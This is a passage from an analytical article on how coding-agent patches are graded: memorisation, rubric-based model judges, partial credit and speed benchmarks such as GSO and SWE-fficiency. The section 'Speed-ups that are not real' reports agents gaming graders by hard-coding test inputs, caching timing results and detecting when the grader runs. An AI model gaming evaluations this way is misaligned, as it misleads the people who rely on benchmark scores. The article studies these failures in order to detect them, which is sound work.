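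Shen and colleagues count patches above the cutoff as memorised, including about a quarter of those from agents. They suggest that agents remember more because the repository gives them more context to prompt recall. A simpler explanation fits the figures equally well. An agent that can read the whole repository, compile it and run the crashing input is also better placed to work out the right fix, and a missing bounds check may have only one natural fix. Shen and colleagues had checked that DiffBLEU detects similar patches, but not whether the similarity comes from memory.

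Changing the code should help to separate the two explanations, since an agent can still reason about altered code but cannot copy an old fix into it unchanged. Shen and colleagues built their benchmark by moving old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and rewriting the code around them. The share of agents' patches scoring above 0.75 fell to between 0% and 1.4%. This drop would be expected if agents had been relying on memory, but the new tasks were also harder. The team had chosen vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, and about 40% of the patches scored 0 because they edited a different part of the program. A patch in the wrong place will not resemble the reference even if the agent remembers the original fix.

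## Grading with rubrics and model judges

A language model can read a patch and say whether it solves the issue. Like a similarity score, this requires no working environment, but a model can also recognize a correct solution that looks nothing like the reference patch. How well it does so depends on what else it has to read and on who wrote the criteria. Researchers have tried four main designs:

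| Design | Who writes the criteria | What the judge sees | What researchers checked it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the reference | nobody; one fixed scale covers every task | issue, reference patch, candidate patch | test results or human labels |
| Rubric drafted from the reference | a model, then two developers | bug report, rubric, candidate patch | the consensus of three people |
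| Rubric written from the repository | an agent that never sees the reference patch | issue, rubric, candidate patch | test results |
| Rubric combined with execution | experienced engineers | task, one criterion, candidate patch | people's verdicts on the same criteria |

### Showing the judge the reference patch

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge of the first kind as a baseline. The judge scores each candidate patch from 1 to 5. A patch gets 5 if it is functionally equivalent to the reference, and 4 if it fixes the core problem but differs a little in approach or style. A partial fix gets 3, a seriously flawed attempt 2, and a patch that fails to address the problem 1. The scale mixes correctness with similarity to the reference, so a correct patch can lose a point just for solving the problem in another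 way.

The prompt for a model judge can state that a correct patch may differ from the reference. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) does this for its adjudicator, a model that sees the reference patch and the maintainers' tests. If a candidate patch fixes the issue but would fail the tests only over details the issue leaves open, the adjudicator must mark it correct and report the tests as overspecified.

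The verifier in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) has the narrower job of predicting what the tests would show. It receives two patches, the fail-to-pass tests and the repository, and decides whether the patches are equivalent. Versions that made a single model call agreed with the real test run 80% to 87% of the time. In some errors, the model identified a difference between the patches but wrongly classified it as irrelevant to the tests. Even a verifier that always agreed with the tests would repeat all of their false rejections and false acceptances.

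### Drafting the rubric from the reference

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, compared a model's verdicts on patches with people's. The patches were for bugs in Google's own code, mostly memory errors and data races in C++, and had already made the failing test pass.

The researchers first checked whether people agree with each other. Three of them each wrote a rubric for five bugs, with access to the reference patch, and then marked 52 patches as valid or invalid. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.31 for these three raters and 0.66 for three new raters who shared one set of rubrics.

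To produce such rubrics at scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the reference patch, then drafts a rubric that states the cause of the bug, lists what a valid fix must do, and gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. One developer edits the draft and another checks the edits. The same model then acts as the judge, with access to the finished rubric but not the reference patch. Developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting parts of them. In 31 drafts they removed needless constraints, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, and in ten they loosened requirements that only a patch mirroring the reference would have met.

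Three people used the finished rubrics to label 115 patches, discussing the ones on which they disagreed. They called 44 valid and 71 invalid. The accuracy figures that Shi and colleagues give for the judge imply these counts:

| What the judge had | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patch, no rubric | 7 | 29 | 0.39 |
| Draft rubric | 15 | 19 | 0.38 |
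| Revised rubric | 3 | 22 | 0.57 |

The revision cut false rejections from fifteen to three but did not reduce false acceptances. This fits the developers' edits, since deleting a requirement can only make a rubric easier to satisfy. The judge with the reference patch was the most lenient of the three, accepting 41% of the invalid patches. On the 81 patches that all three people labelled the same way before discussion, kappa with the revised rubric rose to 0.75, so many of the judge's errors were on patches that people also found hard.

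This comparison favours the revised rubrics because the people who set the labels also used them. In the study, a patch is "valid" if it satisfies the rubric, and a rubric can still require one particular way of writing a fix. The paper's sample rubric, for a C++ variable that no constructor initializes, requires the patch to set the value where the variable is declared, although setting it in every constructor would also fix the bug. The judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that passed the previously failing test. In 61% of those rejections it cited a rule in the rubric, often about style, design or memory management, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch may still fix the bug.

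### Writing the rubric from the repository

A rubric cannot copy the reference patch if its author never sees that patch. In Raghavendra and colleagues' "agentic rubrics" method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository as it stood before the fix, without access to the project's history or the hidden tests. It can search the code, open files and trace function calls. It then writes a list of criteria, often more than twenty, and weights each from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). GPT-5 marks each criterion as met or unmet for a candidate patch.

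Two small open models each made sixteen attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified, and each method picked the attempt it rated highest. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Similarity to the other fifteen attempts | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
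| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Judge with only the issue and the patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice, using the hidden tests | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Rubrics beat generated tests by 7.0 and 5.2 points and patch similarity by 5.6 and 4.6. Preparing a rubric and applying it to sixteen patches cost about $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for tests and $0.74 for similarity. The similarity judge used the 1-to-5 scale described above, but it compared the candidates with a patch that Claude had written, so the experiment doesn't show how well similarity to the human patch would have worked. Generated tests were also at a disadvantage because they had to run in the project's environment and produce different results for good and bad patches.

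The rubric's advantage over a judge with no rubric is smaller, at 3.5 points for Qwen3-32B and 4.0 for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, having a model read each patch without a rubric already gained 14.5 points over a random choice. Most of the rubric's additional gain for that model seems to come from exploring the repository. When Claude wrote the rubrics from the issue text alone, the score dropped by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, to slightly below the judge without a rubric, and by only 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder.

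Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases, in a sample of 100 tasks, where a patch passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 could consult the reference patch and the tests. It classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, usually because the patch had missed the cause of the bug or an important special case, and the other 46% as redundant, overspecified or otherwise mistaken. GPT-5 had also been the original judge, so its review may have been biased toward its earlier verdicts.

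One of the useful cases is matplotlib-26291. Saving a figure that contained a small inset chart crashed when the user asked for tight margins. A candidate patch avoided the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, and it passed the hidden tests. But Matplotlib then leaves the inset out when it calculates the margins, so the saved picture can come out wrong. The rubric required the fix to keep the inset's position and size, and the judge marked that criterion unmet.

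### Combining rubrics with tests

Some recent benchmarks use rubrics to grade what tests cannot easily check. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) covers three kinds of work: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does. Professional engineers write the rubrics. Three experts then review each task, and a criterion is dropped if two of them find it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

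On a refactoring task, the patch must pass the project's tests and meet every criterion marked as essential. In one task from k6, a load-testing tool, the agent had to replace two methods with a single new one and delete the old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but didn't delete the old ones, which a test of the new method would not reveal. It also ran a module again when it should have returned a stored copy, a mistake that a hidden test caught. Judged by tests alone, every model in the comparison would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The share that met all the essential criteria was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, depending on the model.

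The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, sees the task, the patch and one criterion at a time. It must decide whether the patch does what the criterion describes, regardless of whether that is desirable. On 200 verdicts, its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.88. That is far above the figures from Shi and colleagues, but deciding whether a patch deletes a certain function is much easier than deciding whether it is valid. High agreement also doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. And because a patch must meet all the essential criteria, even a small error rate can cause many correct patches to fail. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that a patch met, independently each time, a correct patch facing ten essential criteria would fail 18% of the time.

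*sudo L7* (2026) has 60 open-ended tasks written by senior engineers, with 1,287 grading criteria in total. It relies mainly on rubrics because hidden tests would require every valid solution to pass the same test suite, though 44 tasks also include automatic checks such as the repository's own tests. The engineers give the judge notes that list facts about the repository and the files and lines where it can find them. These notes give the judge some of what it would otherwise have to learn from a reference patch or the code itself. Preparing tasks this carefully takes a lot of time. Maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task for a similar benchmark, described in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*.

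### The Faros AI study

Rubric scores can also measure how good a single patch is, and Gerek and colleagues use them this way in their study at Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. According to its post *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, the company uses the score in a product that compares coding models by replaying a customer's past engineering work. Faros AI therefore has a commercial interest in the result, but it has published the rubrics, the verdicts and a script that recomputes the figures.

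The method is adapted from agentic rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the repository and writes criteria on four axes:

- **File change** covers which files and functions the patch edits, and how contained the edits are.
- **Spec alignment** covers whether the patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity** covers collateral damage, such as weakened tests or needless new dependencies.
- **Runtime** covers how the changed code should behave when it runs, as far as a reader can tell from the diff.

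The main change is an instruction to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet. The agent learns one fact about the reference patch, which is its length. If the reference changes L lines, the agent aims for this many criteria:

```
N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))
```

In practice most rubrics have about ten. The judge, GPT-5.4, then receives the issue, the candidate patch and the criteria, but not their weights. It cannot open the repository or run anything. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

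```
score = Σ wᵢ·sᵢ / Σ wᵢ
```

A rubric costs about $0.25 to write and each patch about half a cent to judge.

### Scoring one patch: django-14122

The reference patch for django-14122 keeps a model's default sort columns out of a query's grouping but still adds columns that a programmer has explicitly sorted by. An agent called Gru removed the step that adds sort columns altogether. That fixes the reported problem but leaves out the explicit columns too, which is a regression. The only fail-to-pass test uses a default sort order, so Gru's patch passed it, and it passed the regression tests as well. These are the rubric's criteria, slightly shortened, and the judge's verdicts:

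| Criterion | Weight | Gru's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits only the grouping logic in `compiler.py` | 3 | no | yes |
| Changes no other files except tests | 2 | no | yes |
| Adds a test for the case in the issue | 1 | no | no |
| Guards the grouping against default sort columns | 3 | no | yes |
| Uses `_meta_ordering` to identify them | 3 | no | yes |
| Still leaves the default order out of the query's sorting | 2 | no | yes |
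| Explicit sort columns still join the grouping | 3 | no | yes |
| Removes or weakens no existing tests | 2 | yes | yes |
| Grouping excludes the default sort columns | 3 | no | yes |
| Default-only sort entries add no columns to the grouping | 2 | no | yes |

The weights add up to 24. Gru's patch meets only one criterion, which has a weight of 2, so it scores 2/24, or 0.083. The reference patch scores 23/24, or 0.958. It misses only the criterion about adding a test, because that test is in the separate test patch.

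The judge caught a regression that the benchmark's tests missed, but the criterion about explicit sorting accounts for only 3 of the 22 points that Gru's patch lost. Gerek and colleagues say the patch arguably meets three of the criteria the judge marked unmet: the one on the query's sorting and the last two in the table. They also say that two criteria, the guard and the use of `_meta_ordering`, describe how the reference patch works rather than what the issue requires. Correcting the three verdicts and removing those two criteria would raise the score from 0.083 to 9/18, or 0.5. The patch deserved a low mark, but mistakes in the rubric or the judging caused most of the gap between it and the reference.

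### How well the scores match test results

Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified, about half of them resolved. They used per-task AUROC to measure whether resolved patches score higher than unresolved patches for the same task. This is the probability that a randomly chosen resolved patch scores higher than a randomly chosen unresolved one from the same task, counting a tie as half. For example, if the resolved patches for a task score 0.9 and 0.7 and the unresolved ones score 0.8 and 0.4, the resolved patch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

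The mean over the 400 tasks with both resolved and unresolved patches was 0.826. The rubric scores ranked the patches perfectly on 27% of these tasks and no better than chance on 9%. The developers had used test results from 85 Verified tasks to tune the instructions for writing rubrics. This could have inflated the mean, but excluding those tasks raised it slightly, to 0.838. File change, spec alignment and runtime, each used alone, separated resolved from unresolved patches about equally well. Integrity barely separated them, at 0.583, because a patch can leave everything else intact without fixing the bug.

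The two groups' scores still overlap considerably. Resolved patches average 0.836 and unresolved ones 0.513. Gerek and colleagues call the judgment lenient when an unresolved patch scores at or above the resolved average, which happened for 645 of 3,606 unresolved patches (17.9%). They call it strict when a resolved patch scores at or below the unresolved average, which happened for 289 of 3,685 (7.8%). These figures are not false acceptance and false rejection rates, partly because the method has no pass mark. A benchmark that set one at 0.836 would accept the same 17.9% of unresolved patches, but it would reject more than 7.8% of the resolved ones. The other reason is that the tests used to label patches as resolved sometimes pass incorrect patches and fail correct ones, so a lenient score can be right.

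In an earlier post, Faros examined lenient scores on SWE-bench Pro by having language models sort 152 patches that failed the tests but scored above the average for passing patches. The models classed 23% as valid solutions that differed in design from the official fix, which would mean the tests wrongly rejected them. In 21%, the judge had overlooked broken or unfinished code that a careful reviewer would have seen in the diff. The largest group, 47%, were near misses that fixed the right thing but failed on a detail. The last two groups are not clearly separated, because the post gives a broken import as an example of both.

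Faros also tried to find broken tasks by looking for disagreement between the rubric and the tests, but this didn't work because the two also disagree on sound tasks.

### How the reference returns

The agent that writes the rubric never sees the content of the reference patch, so the rubric, unlike the tests, can give the reference a low score. The 500 reference patches average 0.814 on their own rubrics, slightly below the average for agents' resolved patches, and 47 of them score under 0.5. A low score can result from a real fault in the merged patch, a rubric that requires too much, or an error by the judge, and the scores alone don't show which.

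Patches that resemble the reference still score higher. Gerek and colleagues found that resolved patches sharing at least half of the reference's token patterns averaged 0.872, while those sharing less averaged 0.777, with the widest gap on the file-change axis. They then divided resolved patches by shared lines instead, using the 198 tasks that had both kinds. The AUROC against failing patches was 0.911 for patches written like the reference and 0.789 for those written differently. The scores measure more than resemblance, since even 0.789 is well above chance. But an agent that solves a problem differently from the reference is more likely to get a score similar to a failing patch's.

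Claude Sonnet 4.6 was trained after all of these fixes were published, so it may have memorized some of them. It could also arrive at the same criteria by reading the code. For example, the attribute `_meta_ordering` was already in the file that django-14122 concerns, and anyone planning a fix there would probably think of using it. Gerek and colleagues cannot tell whether the criteria came from memorized fixes or from the code. Part of the gap may also be justified, because some of the differently written patches are probably wrong and passed only because the tests were weak. The rubric should score those patches lower.

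A rubric can also require an arbitrary choice that differs from the reference's. In django-16667, two criteria require an oversized year to produce the same hyphenated string as other bad dates. The reference patch returns `"0-0-0"` and scores 0.773, while nine patches that failed the tests score 1.0. This is fairer to those nine patches, but the issue doesn't specify either output.

### Errors in the judge's verdicts

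In astropy-8707, users wanted two methods that read file headers to accept raw bytes as well as text. Gru's patch added the conversion to both methods. It also edited a third method in another file and left a fragment of code there:

```python
if isinstance(data, bytes):
    data = data.decode('ascii')
              **kwargs):
```

The last line is not valid Python, so the module can't be imported and the tests can't start. The patch still scored 0.943. The judge marked every integrity and runtime criterion as met, because those criteria concern the two requested methods and none of them covers whether the code is valid. The faulty line was in the diff the judge read. A syntax check would have caught it without the project's environment, but the method doesn't include one. Faros warns customers in its product FAQ that its rubric score alone may not detect runtime errors.

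Identical changes can also get very different scores. The issue in django-10914 asks for a default permission setting on uploaded files, and the reference patch changes one line:

```diff
-FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSIONS = None
+FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSIONS = 0o644
```

Twelve of the fourteen systems that submitted a patch made the same effective change. Four of the twelve changed nothing else, yet three of them scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. The whole difference comes from four criteria, worth 11 of the rubric's 21 points, which cover whether the new default reaches uploaded files and whether users can still override it or turn it off. The answers depend on Django's file-storage code, which none of the twelve patches touches. The judge can't open that code, so its answers are guesses based on the issue and the one changed line. The right answers are the same for all twelve patches, but the judge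 marked all four criteria as met for five of them and as unmet for the other seven.

### The rubric varies more than the judge

The judge's verdicts on any one patch are fairly stable, despite what the two scores in django-10914 might suggest. Gerek and colleagues had it score 400 patches five times each with the same rubrics. The standard deviation of a patch's score averaged 0.020, and 275 of the patches got the same score every time. With rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Raghavendra and colleagues saw the verdict change on only 2% of criteria over five repetitions, and in *SWE Atlas* the judge's verdicts were unanimous on 99.2% of criteria. Repeating the question won't expose an error that the judge makes every time, though. In Gerek and colleagues' study, letting GPT-5.4 reason at greater length raised the average standard deviation to 0.030, but the study doesn't show whether it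 also made the scores more accurate.

All of these tests keep the rubric fixed. When the same agent wrote three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, a patch's score had a standard deviation of 0.081 across rubrics, about four times the variation from repeated judging. The rubrics were almost the same length and weighted the axes in nearly the same way, but they contained different criteria.

| | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
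|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Tasks where four patches kept exactly the same order | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

The second row slightly understates the difference, because the figure for a single rubric requires the same order in all five rounds of judging, while the other figure compares only two rubrics at a time. The mean AUROC stayed between 0.818 and 0.842, so the method separates resolved from unresolved patches about equally well whichever set of rubrics it uses. A score for one patch on one task is much less certain. If the agent wrote the rubric again, a single patch's score would change by about 0.1 on average, which is as large as the gap between a patch that scores 0.75 on one rubric and a different patch that scores 0.85 on another.

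The choice of rubric affects human raters in the same way. In the first experiment by Shi and colleagues, each rater judged the 52 patches once with their own rubric and once with a colleague's. Each rater's two sets of verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. Pairs of different raters using the same rubric agreed better, at 0.53 to 0.84. Averaging a patch's scores over several rubrics would reduce the variation and cost only about $0.25 a rubric. It would not correct a requirement that every rubric gets wrong, which is likely when the same model writes them all.

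## Partial fixes and partial credit

Under the resolved rule, a patch that stops three of a program's four crashes gets 0, the same as an empty patch, whereas a rubric could give it 0.75. An agent's benchmark score is therefore the same whether it nearly finishes its failed tasks or never starts them. A partial fix can also get a 1 if the tests miss the unfinished part, as happened with six of the 22 wrong patches that Wang and colleagues identified by hand.

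### What the SWE-bench software records

The "partial" status in SWE-bench's grading code depends on two fractions, which the code calculates for each candidate patch *p*:

```
f(p) = fail-to-pass tests passed / all fail-to-pass tests
g(p) = pass-to-pass tests passed / all pass-to-pass tests

full      if f(p) = 1 and g(p) = 1
partial   if 0 < f(p) < 1 and g(p) = 1
no        otherwise
```

Few patches can qualify as partial. A patch that passes every fail-to-pass test but breaks one other test is graded "no". Most tasks in the original SWE-bench have only one fail-to-pass test, so f(p) is either 0 or 1 and no patch for those tasks can be partial.

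The status also has no effect on published results. According to SWE-bench's evaluation guide, a run's summary counts resolved and unresolved tasks but not partial fixes. The summary lists empty patches separately because the harness runs no tests on them. The leaderboard ranks systems by the percentage of tasks resolved.

### Why the share of tests passed misleads

The simplest form of partial credit is the percentage of tests that a patch passes. Take a task with 3 fail-to-pass tests and 97 pass-to-pass tests:

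| Patch | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | Share of all tests | f(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 of 3 | 97 of 97 | 97% | 0% |
| Fixes two cases, breaks nothing | 2 of 3 | 97 of 97 | 99% | 67% |
| Fixes all three cases, breaks five tests | 3 of 3 | 92 of 97 | 95% | 100% |
| Fixes all three cases, breaks nothing | 3 of 3 | 97 of 97 | 100% | 100% |

The empty patch gets 97% because that share of the tests already passed before the code was changed. It also scores higher than the patch that fixes the whole bug but breaks five tests. That ranking may be right if the five tests cover something important, but the percentages would be the same if they covered something trivial. Using f(p) alone gives the empty patch no credit but ignores regressions, so SWE-bench's partial status also requires g(p) = 1.

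Near-duplicate tests also distort f(p). Suppose an issue asks a function to accept dates written with slashes and to reject negative years. The pull request's author writes one test for negative years and another that runs on nine dates with slashes, which the test software reports as nine tests. A patch that only adds support for slashes passes 9 of 10, while one that only rejects negative years passes 1 of 10. If the author had put the nine dates in a loop inside a single test, each patch would pass 1 of 2. As Gerek and colleagues point out, the possible values of such a fraction depend on the test suite, and SWE-bench doesn't weight tests by importance.

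One remedy is to group the tests by requirement and score each group separately. If group *j* has weight wⱼ:

```
credit(p) = Σ wⱼ · (tests passed in group j / tests in group j) / Σ wⱼ
```

If the groups have equal weights, each of the two date patches scores 0.5 however the author arranges the tests. But someone has to form the groups and choose the weights, which is most of the work of writing a rubric. Grouping also doesn't help with unfair tests. In sympy-18199, where the tests cover two issues that the agent never saw, a complete fix of the described bug still looks partial or worthless.

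### Scores for 3,606 failing patches

Gerek and colleagues compared their rubric scores with the test records of 3,606 patches that had failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| Fail-to-pass tests passed | Mean rubric score |
|---|---|
| None (2,999 patches) | 0.474 |
| Some | 0.719 |
| All, but the patch broke a test that used to pass | 0.684 |

Partial credit based on fail-to-pass tests would leave 83% of these patches at zero. Rubric scores vary within that group, but the tests can't confirm that the differences are meaningful. Some of the 0.474 is probably credit for not changing things. Read literally, the rubric for django-14122 would give an empty patch 9/24, or 0.375, for meeting four of the ten criteria, such as the one against weakening existing tests. The agent Gru's patch, which fixed the reported problem but caused a regression, scored 0.083.

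Failing patches also contain information about the systems that wrote them. Gerek and colleagues ranked fifteen systems by the average rubric score of their failing patches alone, then by the share of tasks they resolved. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.968, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation remained high after accounting for strong and weak systems failing on different tasks. It was 0.950 when failing patches were compared only with others for the same task, and 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed.

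The test records also seem to show that better agents come closer to passing when they fail. Only 3.8% of the weakest system's failing patches passed any fail-to-pass tests, compared with 29.8% of the strongest system's.

For the strongest system, failing patches scored on average only 0.062 below passing ones, whereas the gap for the weakest was 0.480. Many of the strongest system's failing patches may be nearly correct, and some may be correct patches that overspecified tests rejected, since such tests are more common among the tasks that good agents still fail. The averages don't show how many failures are of each kind.

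### Why the size of a score remains untested

None of this shows that a patch with a score of 0.8 is twice as complete as one with 0.4. Suppose Gerek and colleagues had squared every score, turning 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.4 into 0.16. The order of patches within each task would stay the same, so the per-task AUROC would still be 0.826, but the first patch would now appear four times as complete as the second. The system ranking would probably change little too. Test results give no reason to prefer either scale, because they record only whether a patch passed.

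Gerek and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 0.8 is not a percentage of the task completed, and that they have not established the distances between scores. They suggest having people rank failing patches by how close each is to a finished solution. That would test the order of the scores without relying on the benchmark's tests, but it would not test the distances. Testing those would require a separate measure of progress, such as maintainers' estimates of how much of the work each patch completes.

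### GSO: reaching 95% of the human's speed

Making a program faster has a natural scale for grading. The grader can time the code before and after the human commit and use the improvement as a standard, without comparing the text of the patches.

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, built 102 such tasks from commits in ten codebases, including the numerical library NumPy. A language model wrote performance tests, which time the code and check that its output is unchanged. The agent sees one of these tests, and the grader runs all of them. Let T(h, i) be the running time of test *i* with the human's commit, and T(a, i) the time with the agent's patch. For *n* tests:

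```
sᵢ = T(h, i) / T(a, i)
S  = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Opt_p = true    if S ≥ p and the patch passes the correctness checks
        false   otherwise
```

For each test, s is the running time of the human's version divided by that of the agent's. If the human's version runs in 2 seconds and the agent's in 2.5, then s = 0.8. S is the harmonic mean of these ratios, which keeps one very high ratio from hiding a low one. For example, if a patch makes one test take ten times as long as it does with the human's version, a ratio of 0.1, and scores 1,000 on another, the harmonic mean is 0.2, while the more common geometric mean is 10.

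The main score, Opt@1, is the percentage of tasks on which a single attempt succeeds with *p* = 0.95. GSO turns a continuous measurement into a pass or fail, so the agent in the 2.5-second example gets no credit. Lowering *p* restores some of the lost detail. In the original experiments, every model scored under 5% at *p* = 0.95. At *p* = 0, where a patch only has to be correct, Claude 4.0 reached 70% and o4-mini 45%.

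Scores have risen quickly since then. GSO (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, which collects results from the benchmark's official reports, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. Newer models have since replaced both.

### SWE-fficiency: credit for every speed-up

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, chose a continuous score instead, arguing that a percentage of tasks solved leaves little room to compare systems once most of them succeed. Their 498 tasks come from nine Python projects. The agent receives the code and a script that runs slowly, and has to speed up the script without breaking the project's existing tests. Its speed-up ratio on task *i*, and its overall score on N tasks, are:

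```
SRᵢ   = agent's speed-up / human's speed-up
score = N / Σ 1/max(SRᵢ, 0.001)
```

A score of 1 would mean parity with the human programmers. An agent that achieves a 1.2× speed-up where the human achieved 5× gets 0.24 for the task. If a patch is empty or fails the tests, the benchmark treats the code as unchanged, which is a speed-up of 1×. Doing nothing therefore earns more credit when the human improved the code less. An empty patch would get 0.05 on one pandas task, where the human's speed-up was 20.5×, and 0.72 on another, where it was 1.38×.

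The harmonic mean has a much larger effect here than in GSO, because it combines all the task results into one score. If an agent matched the human on 497 of the 498 tasks and hit the 0.001 floor on the other, its score would be 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues added the floor to keep near-zero ratios from dominating the score. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that such ratios still dominate it. Among eight public submissions, the worst ten tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum in the denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for a third of it.

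An agent can therefore score low even when its typical result is good. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.155, yet its median ratio was 1.006, so on a typical task it was about as fast as the human. Chen and colleagues tried raising the floor to 0.5 so that one bad task would lower the score less. Opus 4.6 then scored 0.952 and moved from third place to first, and six of the eight submissions changed rank. They don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor. A user who cannot tolerate occasional severe slowdowns might prefer the original rule, but can't tell from the published score alone whether an agent is slightly slow everywhere or very slow on ten tasks.

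The best result in the *SWE-fficiency* paper was 0.225, for Claude Opus 4.5. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed MiniMax M3 at 0.348 in June 2026.

GSO and SWE-fficiency disagree on the order of nine of the 28 possible pairs among the same eight submissions. GPT-5 came seventh on one and second on the other. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's pass-or-fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the number of disagreements fell to six, so the scoring rule explains some of the difference and the tasks probably explain much of the rest.

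The human standard also varies, because running times depend on the machine. Chen and colleagues timed the reference patches on four types of cloud computer, three times each, and applied each benchmark's original rule for selecting tasks. For GSO, 39 of 102 reference patches met its rule every time, compared with 411 of 498 for SWE-fficiency. SWE-Perf, a similar benchmark, had the lowest share, with 11 of 140. Its median reference patch changed the running time by only 0.03%, too little to distinguish from noise.

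### Speed-ups that are not real

An agent can get a good time without making the program generally faster, for example by adding a shortcut for the exact input in the test. GSO's prompt, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, tells agents not to do this, and the hidden performance tests catch many that do. SWE-fficiency times only the script the agent has seen. *PerfAgent*, a 2026 paper on a tool for optimizing code, calls the smaller version of SWE-fficiency easier to game for this reason.

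Ma, Hashemi and colleagues describe patches that work only for the array sizes in the script. One patch made a pandas function return its input unchanged, which was fast but wrong. Other agents saved results from one timing run to reuse in the next, or checked whether the grader was running the code. The grading software now rejects both tricks. *SWE-Opt* (2026) recommends timing each patch on a range of inputs, which would also expose narrow shortcuts.

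GSO's tests miss some of these patches too. Shetty and Jain (2025) gave GPT-5 the tests, the human's patch, the agent's patch and a rubric, and asked it several times whether the agent had cheated. By majority vote, it classed 30% of attempts as cheating, and 18% of all attempts were cheats that had passed the correctness tests. The 95% speed requirement removes most of these, because crude tricks are rarely fast enough.

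One task was to speed up selecting rows from a dataset when the row numbers are consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that checked only the first, middle and last numbers. Given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, the code would treat them as consecutive and return row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random rows, none of which exposed the mistake.

GSO's leaderboard now also offers a "hack-adjusted" score that penalizes the patches GPT-5 flags. This score again relies on a model judge that sees the reference patch, and the judge can wrongly flag a patch or wrongly clear one. *PerfAgent* (2026) warns that its own model-based detector may miss subtle tricks or flag legitimate shortcuts.

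### When to give partial credit

Partial credit is most useful for comparing agents on tasks that nearly all of them fail. On GSO in 2025, models whose rates of correct patches differed by 25 percentage points scored almost the same when a patch had to reach 95% of the human commit's speed to pass. Partial credit also helps in choosing among several attempts at one task, as Raghavendra and colleagues do with rubrics. For that purpose, the grader only has to rank the patches correctly.

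In training, partial credit can separate attempts that would otherwise all get 0, but the model will learn whatever the formula rewards. If the reward were the share of all tests passed, an agent on the 100-test task above would earn 0.97 for an empty patch and 0.95 for one that fixed the bug but broke five passing tests, so training would favour the empty patch. Rewarding f(p) only when g(p) = 1 avoids that problem, but it still gives 0 to every attempt that passes no fail-to-pass test, and those made up 83% of the failures on Verified.

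An overall score is a poor guide to whether a bug fix should be merged. A maintainer needs to know which requirement the patch misses, so a list of unmet criteria or failed tests is more useful. A security fix that blocks nine of ten attacks scores 0.9 but leaves the program open to the tenth, and merging it may close the issue before anyone notices the remaining hole. The patch for astropy-8707 scored 0.943 on its rubric even though the module could not be imported.

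Speed-ups are different, because a maintainer can merge a correct patch that makes the code four times faster without knowing that a fivefold speed-up was possible. Chen and colleagues found 66 tasks on which none of ten public submissions reached the human's speed. On 65 of them, at least one submission produced a correct patch that sped up the existing code. GSO's rule gives such patches no credit, although a maintainer might want them.

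## Extra changes and what maintainers reject

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) gives an invented example of a patch with extra changes. An issue reports that `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`. An agent adds the missing check, but it also adds a guard against inputs of the wrong type, adds a debug message, and renames a local variable. The test only calls the function with an empty string, so it passes with or without the other three edits. Under the resolved rule, this patch scores the same as one that contains only the check. A maintainer, who has to read all four edits and maintain the resulting code, might well prefer the shorter patch.

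### What regression tests can notice

How well the pass-to-pass tests catch unwanted side effects depends on the kind of extra change:

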